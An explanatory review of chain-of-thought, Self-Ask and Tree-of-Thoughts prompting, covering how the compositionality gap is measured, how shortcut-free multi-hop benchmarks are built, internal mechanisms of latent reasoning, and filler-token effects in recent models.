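# Tree-of-Thoughts and Self-Ask compared with chain-of-thought on compositional and social reasoning

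## The three prompting methods and the two kinds of task

Chain-of-thought, Self-Ask and Tree-of-Thoughts are prompting methods from 2022 and 2023 that get a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. They are meant for problems that can't be solved by recalling a single fact, such as compositional questions, which need several facts or operations in sequence, and social questions, which depend on what people believe, want or feel.

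### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Picking one, appending it and running the model again produces an answer token by token. The probability of a whole text x of n tokens is therefore a product, which Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, take as their starting point:

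p(x) = p(x[1]) × p(x[2] | x[1]) × … × p(x[n] | x[1], …, x[n−1])

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token every time. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so each run gives a different text, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the runs differ. Both methods only add tokens to the end of the text, so a bad early token stays in place and every later token depends on it.

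The prompt is the text the model continues. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction. A few-shot prompt also contains a few solved examples, which *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 58 text prompting techniques, calls exemplars. In direct answering, the usual baseline, the prompt requests only the answer, any exemplars give only the answer to each question, and the model produces the answer y straight from the question x. The model then has to do any intermediate work inside the network without writing it down, which researchers call latent reasoning.

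### What each method adds

Chain-of-thought (CoT) puts the intermediate work into the text. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After an exemplar with a bare answer, the model outputs 27. After the same exemplar with its working written out, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the model samples steps z₁ to zₙ in turn, each conditional on the question and the steps before it, and then the answer:

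zᵢ ~ p(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), then y ~ p(y | x, z₁, …, zₙ)

In practice, a chain of thought is one continuous piece of text, and nobody fixes in advance whether a step is a phrase or a paragraph. A zero-shot version drops the exemplars and appends a phrase such as "Let's think step by step."

Wei and colleagues used grade-school word problems to test two simpler explanations for why chain-of-thought prompting helps. To test whether the model merely benefits from more computation before it answers, they had it output a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. To test whether the exemplars merely help the model access relevant knowledge, they moved the chain of thought to after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as direct answering, which suggests that the content of the steps matters and that the steps have to come before the answer. Among the models of 2022, the benefit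 appeared only in those with around 100 billion parameters, and it was tiny or negative on single-step problems.

A single chain can still go wrong at any step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, propose self-consistency, which samples k chains independently, discards the reasoning and returns the most common answer. With 40 chains, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the word-problem benchmark GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting requires answers that can be matched, so it suits numbers or names better than essays. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, derive a built-in limit of voting by treating each chain as a coin flip with some probability of being right. Sampling more chains makes the majority more likely to be right when that probability is above one half, but less likely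 when it is below.

Self-Ask, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds explicit sub-questions to the chain. The model first writes whether follow-up questions are needed. If they are, it writes and answers them before answering the original question. A CoT chain often breaks the problem down the same way implicitly, but in Self-Ask the model writes each part as a question with its own answer, so a researcher can check each answer separately or send the question to a search engine.

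Tree-of-Thoughts (ToT) adds alternative steps to CoT and a way to choose among them. A state in the tree is the question plus the steps written so far. The model acts as a generator, proposing several next steps from that state, and as an evaluator, rating how promising the resulting partial solutions look. An ordinary search algorithm then decides which to extend and which to abandon, and it can backtrack to an earlier state when a branch fails. In *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024) describe CoT as a path, self-consistency as several parallel paths from one root, and ToT as a tree whose branches can share their early steps. Unlike self-consistency, which compares only finished answers, ToT depends on the model's ability to judge partial solutions.

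### Compositional tasks

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) define a compositional task as one whose answer comes from applying one function to the input and another to the result, written g(f(x)). For example, if x is the novel *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, f gives a book's author and g gives an author's birth year, then f(x) is John Boyne and g(f(x)) is 1971. The functions can also be arithmetic or linguistic, as in tasks where the model has to add 100 to a number and double it, or find the antonym of a word and translate it into Spanish.

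Each lookup or operation is a hop, and the unstated result that links one hop to the next is the bridge entity, here John Boyne. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) generalizes this to a k-hop question, which starts from an entity e₀ and applies k relations one after another, eᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ(eᵢ). The entities e₁ to eₖ₋₁ are bridge entities, and eₖ is the answer.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows what the prompting methods change. The model has to complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity, which connects the song to the answer, is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono.

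- With direct answering, the model's next words have to be "Yoko Ono". Lennon's name appears nowhere in the text, and if the network resolves the performer at all it does so internally.
- With CoT, the model might write that John Lennon performed Imagine and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, and then give the answer. When it reaches the second hop the bridge entity is already on the page, so what remains is close to a one-hop question.
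- With Self-Ask, the model would state that a follow-up question is needed, ask who performed Imagine, answer John Lennon, ask who John Lennon's spouse was, answer Yoko Ono, and repeat that as the final answer.

A model can answer such a question correctly without combining two facts. For example, "Yoko Ono" is a likely guess for any question about a famous performer's spouse. To exclude such cases, Biran and colleagues also ran each question with a piece missing, as "The spouse of the performer is" and as "The spouse of Imagine is", and discarded the question if the model still produced the right name. The compositionality gap measures the opposite failure, in which a model gets both hops right separately but the combined question wrong.

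Puzzles with several steps are compositional in a looser sense. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Later steps use the results of earlier ones, as in a two-hop question, but the wording of the puzzle does not determine the steps. The Imagine question has one sensible decomposition, which a reader can get from its grammar, while the Game of 24 allows many first moves, some of which make 24 impossible to reach. One would expect explicit sub-questions to help with the Imagine question, and search to help with the puzzle.

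### Social tasks

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, know, want or feel, including beliefs that are false. The standard test is the Sally-Anne story, which psychologists introduced in 1985. In the version in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), Sally puts her sandwich on the table in front of Anne and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the sandwich under the couch. The person taking the test must say where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The sandwich is under the couch, but Sally did not see Anne move it, so she will look on the table. Someone who answers both questions correctly has distinguished where the sandwich is from where Sally believes it is.

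"Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question because it concerns one person's belief. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order, and the nesting can go further. The depth of nesting, called the belief order, is somewhat like the number of hops. But the steps are harder to identify from the question, because answering requires working out who was present at which event, and the question about Sally does not mention that. It is less obvious in advance which of the three methods should help.

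Language models now solve the classic version of the test, but this leaves open how they do it. Hu and colleagues note that "having theory of mind" could mean either giving the answers people give or reaching them by the computations people use. They compare the problem to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and touches the dot. A robot programmed to raise its arm whenever a red dot comes into view would pass without recognising anything.

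*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides some evidence about the computations, mainly from one mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Sahin and colleagues found components in its middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and others in later layers that retrieve the answer. The mechanism appears to be general rather than specific to reasoning about minds, although they leave open whether there is belief-specific processing as well. Comparisons of prompting methods mostly count correct answers, so they bear on Hu and colleagues' question about behaviour and only indirectly on their question about computation.

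### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If ToT scores higher than CoT in an experiment, we can attribute the difference to the search only if the other things that affect accuracy were the same for both methods.

A comparison of prompting methods should use the same model throughout, since a method can help one model and hurt another. The examples in the prompt should also be the same, because even their order can matter. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering them moved GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4% on a sentiment test. For this reason, Wang, Wei and colleagues reused the CoT paper's prompts when they tested self-consistency. Keeping examples equal is harder when the methods need different prompts. In the Game of 24 experiment by Yao and colleagues, the direct and CoT prompts contained five solved games, while the ToT prompt for proposing steps contained one.

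Outside help is easy to overlook. A Self-Ask prompt connected to a search engine gives the model facts that a plain CoT prompt doesn't, and so does a prompt in which the experimenter has included the correct sub-answers. Feedback is another form of outside help. One baseline in the Game of 24 experiment let the model revise its answer up to ten times and, unlike CoT and ToT, included a report after each attempt on whether the equation was correct.

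The token budget is the amount of text a method uses per question, which Wang, Jain and colleagues define as input tokens plus output tokens. They also consider monetary cost, since input and output tokens may have different prices, and the number of calls to the model, but they prefer tokens because these track both expense and delay. The number of calls can mislead because a call with a long transcript uses more tokens than one with a short question. ToT uses tokens for its evaluations as well as its proposals, so it uses far more text than a single chain. The natural comparison is with self-consistency, using enough chains to match ToT's budget. When Wang, Jain and colleagues gave self-consistency the same budget as two other elaborate methods, multi-agent debate and the self-critique method Reflexion, it matched or beat both on all five of their datasets.

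### The direct answer and the reasoning model

The direct-answering baseline can be contaminated by reasoning that the model writes out unprompted. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons of CoT with direct answering and found that 16 did nothing to prevent this. Many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt forbids it. The experimenters therefore forced an answer by writing its opening themselves and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens. For the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, CoT added 2.7 points on competition mathematics over answers given when the prompt asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points over forced answers.

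The choice of baseline has less effect on the size of the gain for multi-hop questions, at least among the 29 smaller open models in the same study. The median gain from CoT was only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. In 21% of model pairs, however, switching baselines changed which model gained more.

Reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering without being prompted to, make the problem permanent. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a simple recipe for the precursor model R1-Zero. The model reasons freely, its final answer is checked automatically, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers in the required format. During training, its chains grew longer and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains came to include checks of earlier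 steps and attempts at alternative approaches, all within one continuous text, whereas ToT uses a separate evaluator and a search algorithm to do these things.

A model trained to reason before answering produces CoT even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Ariel and colleagues report that reasoning can no longer be switched off in the current flagship models of three leading developers. An experiment that adds Self-Ask or ToT to one of these models therefore measures what the method adds to a long chain of thought, while the same experiment on GPT-3 or GPT-4 measured what it added to a model without that training.

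## Measuring the compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of compositional questions that a model gets wrong, out of those whose sub-questions it answers correctly when asked separately. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) introduced both the measure and Self-Ask. The measure separates failures to combine facts from failures caused by a missing fact. For example, a model may fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" because it can't identify the performer, and that failure doesn't count towards the gap. The failure does count if the model can identify both the performer and the performer's spouse when asked separately.

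Measuring the gap takes three prompts per question, one for each hop and one for the combined question. The prompt for the second hop names the bridge entity. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) includes a small version of this test with 20 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered every hop correctly but only 12 of the 20 combined questions, a gap of 40%. With different phrasing of the combined questions, it answered 14 correctly, a gap of 30%. A typical error was stopping at the bridge entity, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

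According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on natural-language questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reuses 6,547 questions from one of their datasets, Compositional Celebrities. These questions ask about attributes of a celebrity's birthplace, such as the country's capital. According to Venuto and Venuto's *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the main results were that larger models did not solve the problem, but writing out intermediate steps narrowed the gap.

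### One set of answers, three percentages

Written as a formula, with N for the number of questions, the gap is

gap = N(both hops right, combined question wrong) / N(both hops right)

Papers that cite Press and colleagues don't all divide by the same thing. Suppose a model answers 100 combined questions and all their hops, with these results:

| | Combined question right | Combined question wrong | Total |
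|---|---|---|---|
| Both hops right | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| At least one hop wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

In 20 cases, the model answered both hops correctly but got the full question wrong. The compositionality gap is therefore 40%, since both hops were right in 50 questions. The same 20 cases are 20% of all 100 questions and 33% of the 60 wrong answers.

Khandelwal and Pavlick divide by the 50, as the caption of their main chart makes clear, though their written definition could be read as dividing by all 100. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the same denominator but count the successes, so they would report 30 of 50, or 60%. They call this "latent composability" when the model answers without writing out the bridge entity.

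In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculate the gap as a share of all the problems. A strong model listed intermediate sub-goals and their answers for each of 354 mathematics problems. A problem falls into the "composition gap" if the tested model solved every sub-goal on its own but never solved the full problem, even with all the sub-goals and their answers in the prompt. This happened on 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, and on 24–37% after they removed apparent grading errors.

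Those percentages are close to a conventional gap of 40% only by coincidence. Failing when given every intermediate answer is a stricter condition than failing unaided. Wang, Ma and colleagues also kept only problems that one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had failed eight times while solving each sub-goal at least once. They did not test the last step of a solution separately, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. Some of the failures may therefore come from a hard last step.

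Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, measure compositional failure as a share of the questions the model got wrong. Their abstract gives a figure of up to 18% in tests across five languages. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) also uses wrong answers as the denominator and reports 87.3%, but for a broader kind of failure. It counts every wrong answer that a model gave after its searches had found the evidence for the right one, whether or not the model could answer each hop separately.

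The choice of denominator matters most when comparing a weak model with a strong one. If the model in the table learned more facts but got no better at combining them, it might answer both hops correctly on 80 questions and still get the combined question wrong on 40% of those, or 32. On the other 20 questions, with the same accuracy as before, it would get 4 right and 16 wrong. The gap would still be 40%, but failures of combination would rise from 20% to 32% of all questions, and from 33% to 67% of wrong answers. Someone who looked only at the last figure could conclude that the model had become much worse at combining facts.

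Even the conventional gap has a weakness when used to compare models, because each model is measured only on the questions whose hops it knows, and these differ between models. If a strong model knows more obscure facts, its gap is measured on more obscure questions. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore also compare models on just the questions for which all of them know both hops.

The gap excludes the 10 questions in the lower left of the table, where the model got the combined question right without getting both hops right, by luck or by some route that bypasses them. Meng and colleagues count such cases separately, as a share of the correct combined answers, which here would be 10 of 40.

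A different approach is to compare overall accuracies. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, chained pairs of grade-school word problems so that the answer to one became a number in the other. In one pair, the model has to work out that there are 6 female Scottish unicorns and then use 6 as the size of a locker. If a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second ones separately, it should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. Their measure is the shortfall:

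Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

The model in the table gets each hop right on 70 questions, so we would expect it to get 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the combined questions right. It gets 40%, so Δ is −9 points. Δ is easy to compute, but it includes the lucky answers and assumes that success on one hop is independent of success on the other. That assumption is reasonable for two unrelated word problems but less so for two facts about the same singer.

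Most models in this study fell short of the expected accuracy, even though the prompt asked them to explain their answers step by step. In four model families, the cheaper model's shortfall was 2 to 12 times that of the more expensive model, although the two often scored similarly on single problems. So chain-of-thought does not always close the gap when each "hop" is itself a problem with several steps. Some models solved the first problem but then made small errors in the second, such as overlooking a detail, that they did not make when given that problem alone.

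### Model size and reasoning training

Khandelwal and Pavlick extended the measurement to newer models and a wider range of tasks, 18 in all, each of the form g(f(x)). Nine involve facts, such as finding the capital of a landmark's country or the chief executive of a product's company. Three take the antonym of a word and translate it into Spanish, German or French. Four are arithmetic, for example adding 10 and then doubling. One removes the last letter of a word and reverses the rest, and one rotates a colour's hue and names the result.

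Each prompt contained ten randomly chosen solved examples of the task, followed by the new input. The examples were pairs of input and output, with no intermediate steps or description of the task. The model answered with greedy decoding, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly. Some tasks can also be done in the other order, such as translating a word before finding its antonym. For these tasks, a question counted as known only if the model also got the hops in that other order right.

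On the full set of tasks, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed between 20% and 100% of the combined questions whose individual hops it answered correctly, depending on the task. Across tasks, there was zero correlation between how often it answered the hops correctly and how often it answered the combined questions correctly.

For a broader range of models they used four of the tasks, with 100 questions each: antonym to Spanish, adding 100 and doubling, park to country to capital, and book to author to birth year. The gaps were as follows:

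| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1B to 405B parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1B to 32B parameters | 74% → 49% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% and 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% and 31% |

Size clearly helped here, but with diminishing returns, and the instruction-tuned 405B model did no better than Llama 3 70B. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) instead found that size made no difference, after training GPT-2 models of 124 to 774 million parameters on the facts and then asking questions about them. All three models got at least 93% of the single hops right but only 1% of the two-hop questions. The largest of them is smaller than the smallest Llama model in the table, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

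Reasoning training also helped, much more for o4-mini than for DeepSeek-R1, but it would be risky to read much into the difference. OpenAI has published little about how o4-mini differs from GPT-4o, and Khandelwal and Pavlick don't offer a cause for its improvement. Both reasoning models were limited to 2,000 reasoning tokens, which may have hurt their performance on some questions. The sample of 400 questions per model is also small. If a model got every hop right on perhaps 200 of them, the margin of error on a 40% gap would be about 7 points either way. DeepSeek-R1's 10-point improvement is close to what chance alone could produce, while o4-mini's 31-point improvement is well beyond it.

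The prompt format probably accounts for part of the gap. From ten pairs of book titles and years, the model has to work out that the year is the author's birth year and not, say, the year of publication. When Khandelwal and Pavlick put an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2" before the examples, a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. Some of the failures in the main results may therefore occur because the model didn't work out what the task was. Prompts with instructions are closer to the questions Press and colleagues asked, which stated in words what the model had to find.

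### Two routes to the same answer

A model that gets g(f(x)) right may have computed f(x) first, or it may have gone directly from x to the answer, as if it had memorised the pair. Both routes give the same answer, so Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the network's internals.

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. The model converts only the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the earlier layers, which gives a ranking of the vocabulary at each layer. Khandelwal and Pavlick scored the intermediate result, f(x), as one divided by its rank, so it scored 1 if it ranked first and 0.1 if it ranked tenth. They used its highest score in any layer as their indicator that the model had computed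 it.

In Llama 3 3B, the indicator was high for nearly every question in the antonym-to-Spanish task. Given "bogus", for instance, one would expect the model to show "authentic" in its middle layers before "auténtico" appeared. When the task was to get from a film to its director's birth year, the indicator was low for almost every question, and the birth year appeared without any visible trace of the director. Across all tasks, the indicator was either low (below 0.1) or high (at least 0.5) for 82% of the questions.

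The models were only slightly more accurate on tasks where they computed the bridge entity. Differences in the indicator accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks (r² = 0.22), and for 8% to 45% in four other models. One reason the relationship is weak is that models can often answer without the bridge entity. A model that has learned to associate a film with a year doesn't need the director to get the year right. The other reason is that computing the bridge entity doesn't guarantee that the model will complete the second hop, and the indicator was high on many questions that the model failed.

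The geometry of the model's vocabulary was a better predictor of the route. The model represents each token as a point in a high-dimensional space. For some tasks, shifting every input by the same distance and direction lands close to the correct answers. The better this shift worked for a task, the less the model showed the intermediate result (r² = 0.65). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models treat these associations between inputs and answers as single units, and combine steps only where no such unit exists.

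The logit lens can miss a bridge entity that the network stores in another form, and it can show one that the network doesn't use. To test whether the network uses the entity, Khandelwal and Pavlick took the hidden state carrying one word's antonym from a run translating it into German, and inserted it into a run translating another word's antonym into Spanish. The original answer lost most of its support, and the Spanish translation of the inserted antonym gained some, so the model was using the antonym it had computed. The effects were smaller on the product-to-company tasks.

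Biran and colleagues also found bridge entities in many failed questions, using a method that has the model describe in words what a hidden state represents. In Llama 3 8B, they could read out the bridge entity in 46% of the questions the model got right and 46% of those it got wrong. But it first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in the failed questions, compared with layer 8.9 in the others. The network runs through its layers once, in order, so a later appearance leaves fewer layers for the second lookup.

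They tested this explanation by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could process it again. For up to 66% of the failed questions, copying between some pair of layers produced the right answer. They searched for a working pair separately for each question, so 66% is an upper limit on what this method could achieve. Still, the result suggests that in many failures the model has the information but too few remaining layers to use it.

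The second hop also appears to benefit less from model size. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The larger models showed signs of recalling the bridge entity more often, but they did not show signs of using it to find the answer more often. Both signs occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

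### Right answers from co-occurring names

If a model has often seen a person's name in the same texts as the answer, it may produce the answer without combining any facts, and the question still counts as a success. Yang, Kassner and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks for the host country of the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could give that answer because Johansson's name often appears near "United States", or because "United States" is a good guess whenever a sentence calls for a country.

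Biran and colleagues delete part of the question and check whether the model still answers correctly, which catches many guesses made from only part of the question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues argue that excluding answers that come from co-occurring names isn't enough, so they built the SOCRATES dataset to exclude guesses as well.

They started with pairs of facts from Wikidata, an open database. Each fact is well known, but people rarely write about the two together. They dropped a question if the person and the answer had another obvious connection, which would exclude the question about Johansson because she is American. They also dropped questions whose bridge entity is apparent from the name, such as those about the country of the University of Washington. They had two language models guess the country from the name alone and removed the question if either was right.

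The strictest filter removed a question if any version of the starting name and any version of the answer appeared together in even one training document. Because the training data of most commercial models is secret, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used six public training collections, with about 4.8 billion different documents, as a stand-in. After some further trimming, 7,232 questions remained.

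Two more exclusions depended on the model under test. They left out questions the model still answered correctly when the person's name or the whole description of the bridge entity was removed, because it might have guessed. They also left out questions where the model wrote the bridge entity before the answer, because it had in effect used a short chain of thought.

Among 41 models from 2024 and earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored highest without written steps, at 8.4% and 7.6%. These models thus had a compositionality gap of more than 90%, the share of combined questions they failed despite knowing each hop. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o reached 92.8%. Accuracy rose greatly with model size when models used chain-of-thought, but only slightly when they didn't.

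Accuracy depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, GPT-4o got 84.5% right without written steps and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, they got 5.7% and 6.7%. Year questions make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions in SOCRATES, because the co-occurrence filter had removed most of the others, so the overall score mainly reflects performance on birth years and founding years. The country results rest on at most 166 questions, and Yang, Kassner and colleagues suspect that the models did well on them because training texts so often discuss facts about countries together. Neither the country results nor the year results support a general claim that models of 2024 could or couldn't combine facts internally.

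To see how much the filters mattered, the researchers also built a dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts. The models appeared to combine facts about three times as often on it. The researchers then looked up the 8,693 questions in Compositional Celebrities and found that for 85.3% of them, the celebrity and the answer appeared together somewhere in Dolma, a large public training collection. The share was 100% for questions about the capital of the celebrity's birth country and 20.5% for questions about that country's name in Urdu. Appearing together once doesn't prove that a model used the connection, but to the extent that models did, the gap Press and colleagues measured understates how often models fail to combine facts.

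### Invented facts

Filtering can reduce shortcuts, but nobody can be certain that two names never appeared together in a commercial model's training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included questions that combined such facts about other fictional couples, which gave the models examples of the task.

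The models learned the separate facts. When asked which city Russ's spouse was born in, they usually answered correctly with CoT. Without written steps, they did no better than chance, which is a compositionality gap of close to 100%.

The models could sometimes combine facts. When Balesni and colleagues invented only one of the facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and asked about the real creator of that language, Llama 3 8B got about 20% right without written steps. It knew over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones. If it answered correctly only when it knew both facts, it combined them in roughly 30% of those cases, a gap of about 70%. The model also had some success when both facts were invented but had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. The gap therefore depends on how the model learned the facts as well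 as on whether it knows them.

Balesni and colleagues propose an explanation. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to start from "Hay" as an input. To work out internally where Russ's spouse was born, the model has to use its own output as an input, and the network may represent the two differently.

Experiments with small models trained from scratch support something like this. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught an eight-layer model a set of artificial facts and showed it only some of them in combination. The model later succeeded on new combinations when it had seen the second-hop fact in a combination during training, but failed when it had seen that fact only on its own, even though it knew the fact. The lower layers had found the bridge entity correctly,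 but the upper layers had learned only to put a finished answer into words, not to look up anything new, because single facts never required more of them.

Venuto and Venuto closed the gap in a similar model without changing its architecture. They showed the model each individual fact a second time, with a placeholder in front so that the fact sat in the position of a second hop. Accuracy on combinations of facts that the model had only seen separately rose from near zero to perfect. The model needed both the repositioned facts and some examples of combining facts, and failed without either one. Whether the same change would work when training a large language model is an open question.

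This explanation also fits the success of chain-of-thought on two-hop questions. Once the model has generated "Hay", the name enters at the first layer like any other input, so all the layers are available for the second lookup.

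## Answering two-hop questions without written steps

CoT and Self-Ask can improve the answer to a two-hop question only if the model would have answered it incorrectly without written steps. Most 2024 models got such questions wrong once researchers removed the shortcuts. Newer models can combine more facts internally, so how much these methods can help depends on the model tested.

### Accuracy on two, three and four hops

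A dataset from January 2026 measures how well models answer multi-hop questions without written steps, using facts they have already learned. Each chain begins with a question whose answer is a whole number n, such as someone's age at death, an element's atomic number or a US state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The next question uses that number, for example by asking which element has atomic number n, which state was the nth to join the union, or who won a certain prize in the year 1900 + n. Further hops may ask for a state's motto or the day of the month on which a prize-winner was born. A simple two-hop question asks for the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death.

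Numbers are useful bridge entities because few texts connect someone's age at death with a chemical element. Every template has enough possible answers and intermediate values that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The dataset also avoids hops that hardly require a lookup. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common way to refer to Andrew Johnson that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two. The dataset's main weakness is that its questions are not very varied.

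The models had to give the answer immediately, with nothing before it:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's two-hop score is still much higher than GPT-4o's in 2024. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly answered 5.7% of shortcut-free two-hop questions in which the bridge entity was a year.

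These percentages are accuracy over all questions, so they count questions with a hop the model doesn't know as failures. The compositionality gap would exclude those questions. For Claude Opus 4.5 the difference is small, because it answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. Only Opus 4.5 was checked this way, so part of the improvement since GPT-4 may come from knowing more facts.

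The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. One possible reason is that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, who don't appear in that subset.

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the experimenter wrote the opening of its answer, gave it 20 solved examples, limited the output to 20 tokens and counted any response containing reasoning as wrong. The model could still have reasoned without the service returning the text, and the experimenter put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Near-chance accuracy on four-hop questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, which should have produced much higher scores there. The unusual format may also have lowered the scores.

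A variant of the test suggests that the difficulty is doing the lookups in sequence. When asked to add two recalled numbers that can be looked up at the same time, such as an atomic number and an age at death, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, which requires another lookup after the addition, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%.

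### Filler tokens

The filler tokens in the table are the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. They contain no information about the answer, yet they nearly doubled Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions and Gemini's on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

In 2022, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found no benefit from letting a model output a row of dots before its answer. The ability seems to be new, and not all current models have it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a test of 13 recent models on arithmetic, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus gained the most, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, going from 98.5% to 100% on four-digit multiplication.

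In a standard transformer, each filler token adds a column of hidden states in which the model can work on the question. But the longest sequence of dependent steps stays the same, because information moves only upwards through the layers. Filler could still help by allowing several attempts at the same lookup, or by letting the model finish the first lookup in fewer layers.

### Models from later in 2026

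In an informal test, Subramani wrote 24 questions and put each of them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. The prompt told the models to give the answer as their very first token, and OpenAI's service reported zero reasoning tokens for every response. One group of questions shows the effect of adding hops at the start of a chain. All of them ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom a capital city's airport is named. They differ in how they identify the capital:

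| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

By Subramani's rough summary, Astra can manage four or five hops even when some facts are fairly rare, and Sol can manage two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions. These are too few to show much about the average multi-hop question, and the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. But Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training.

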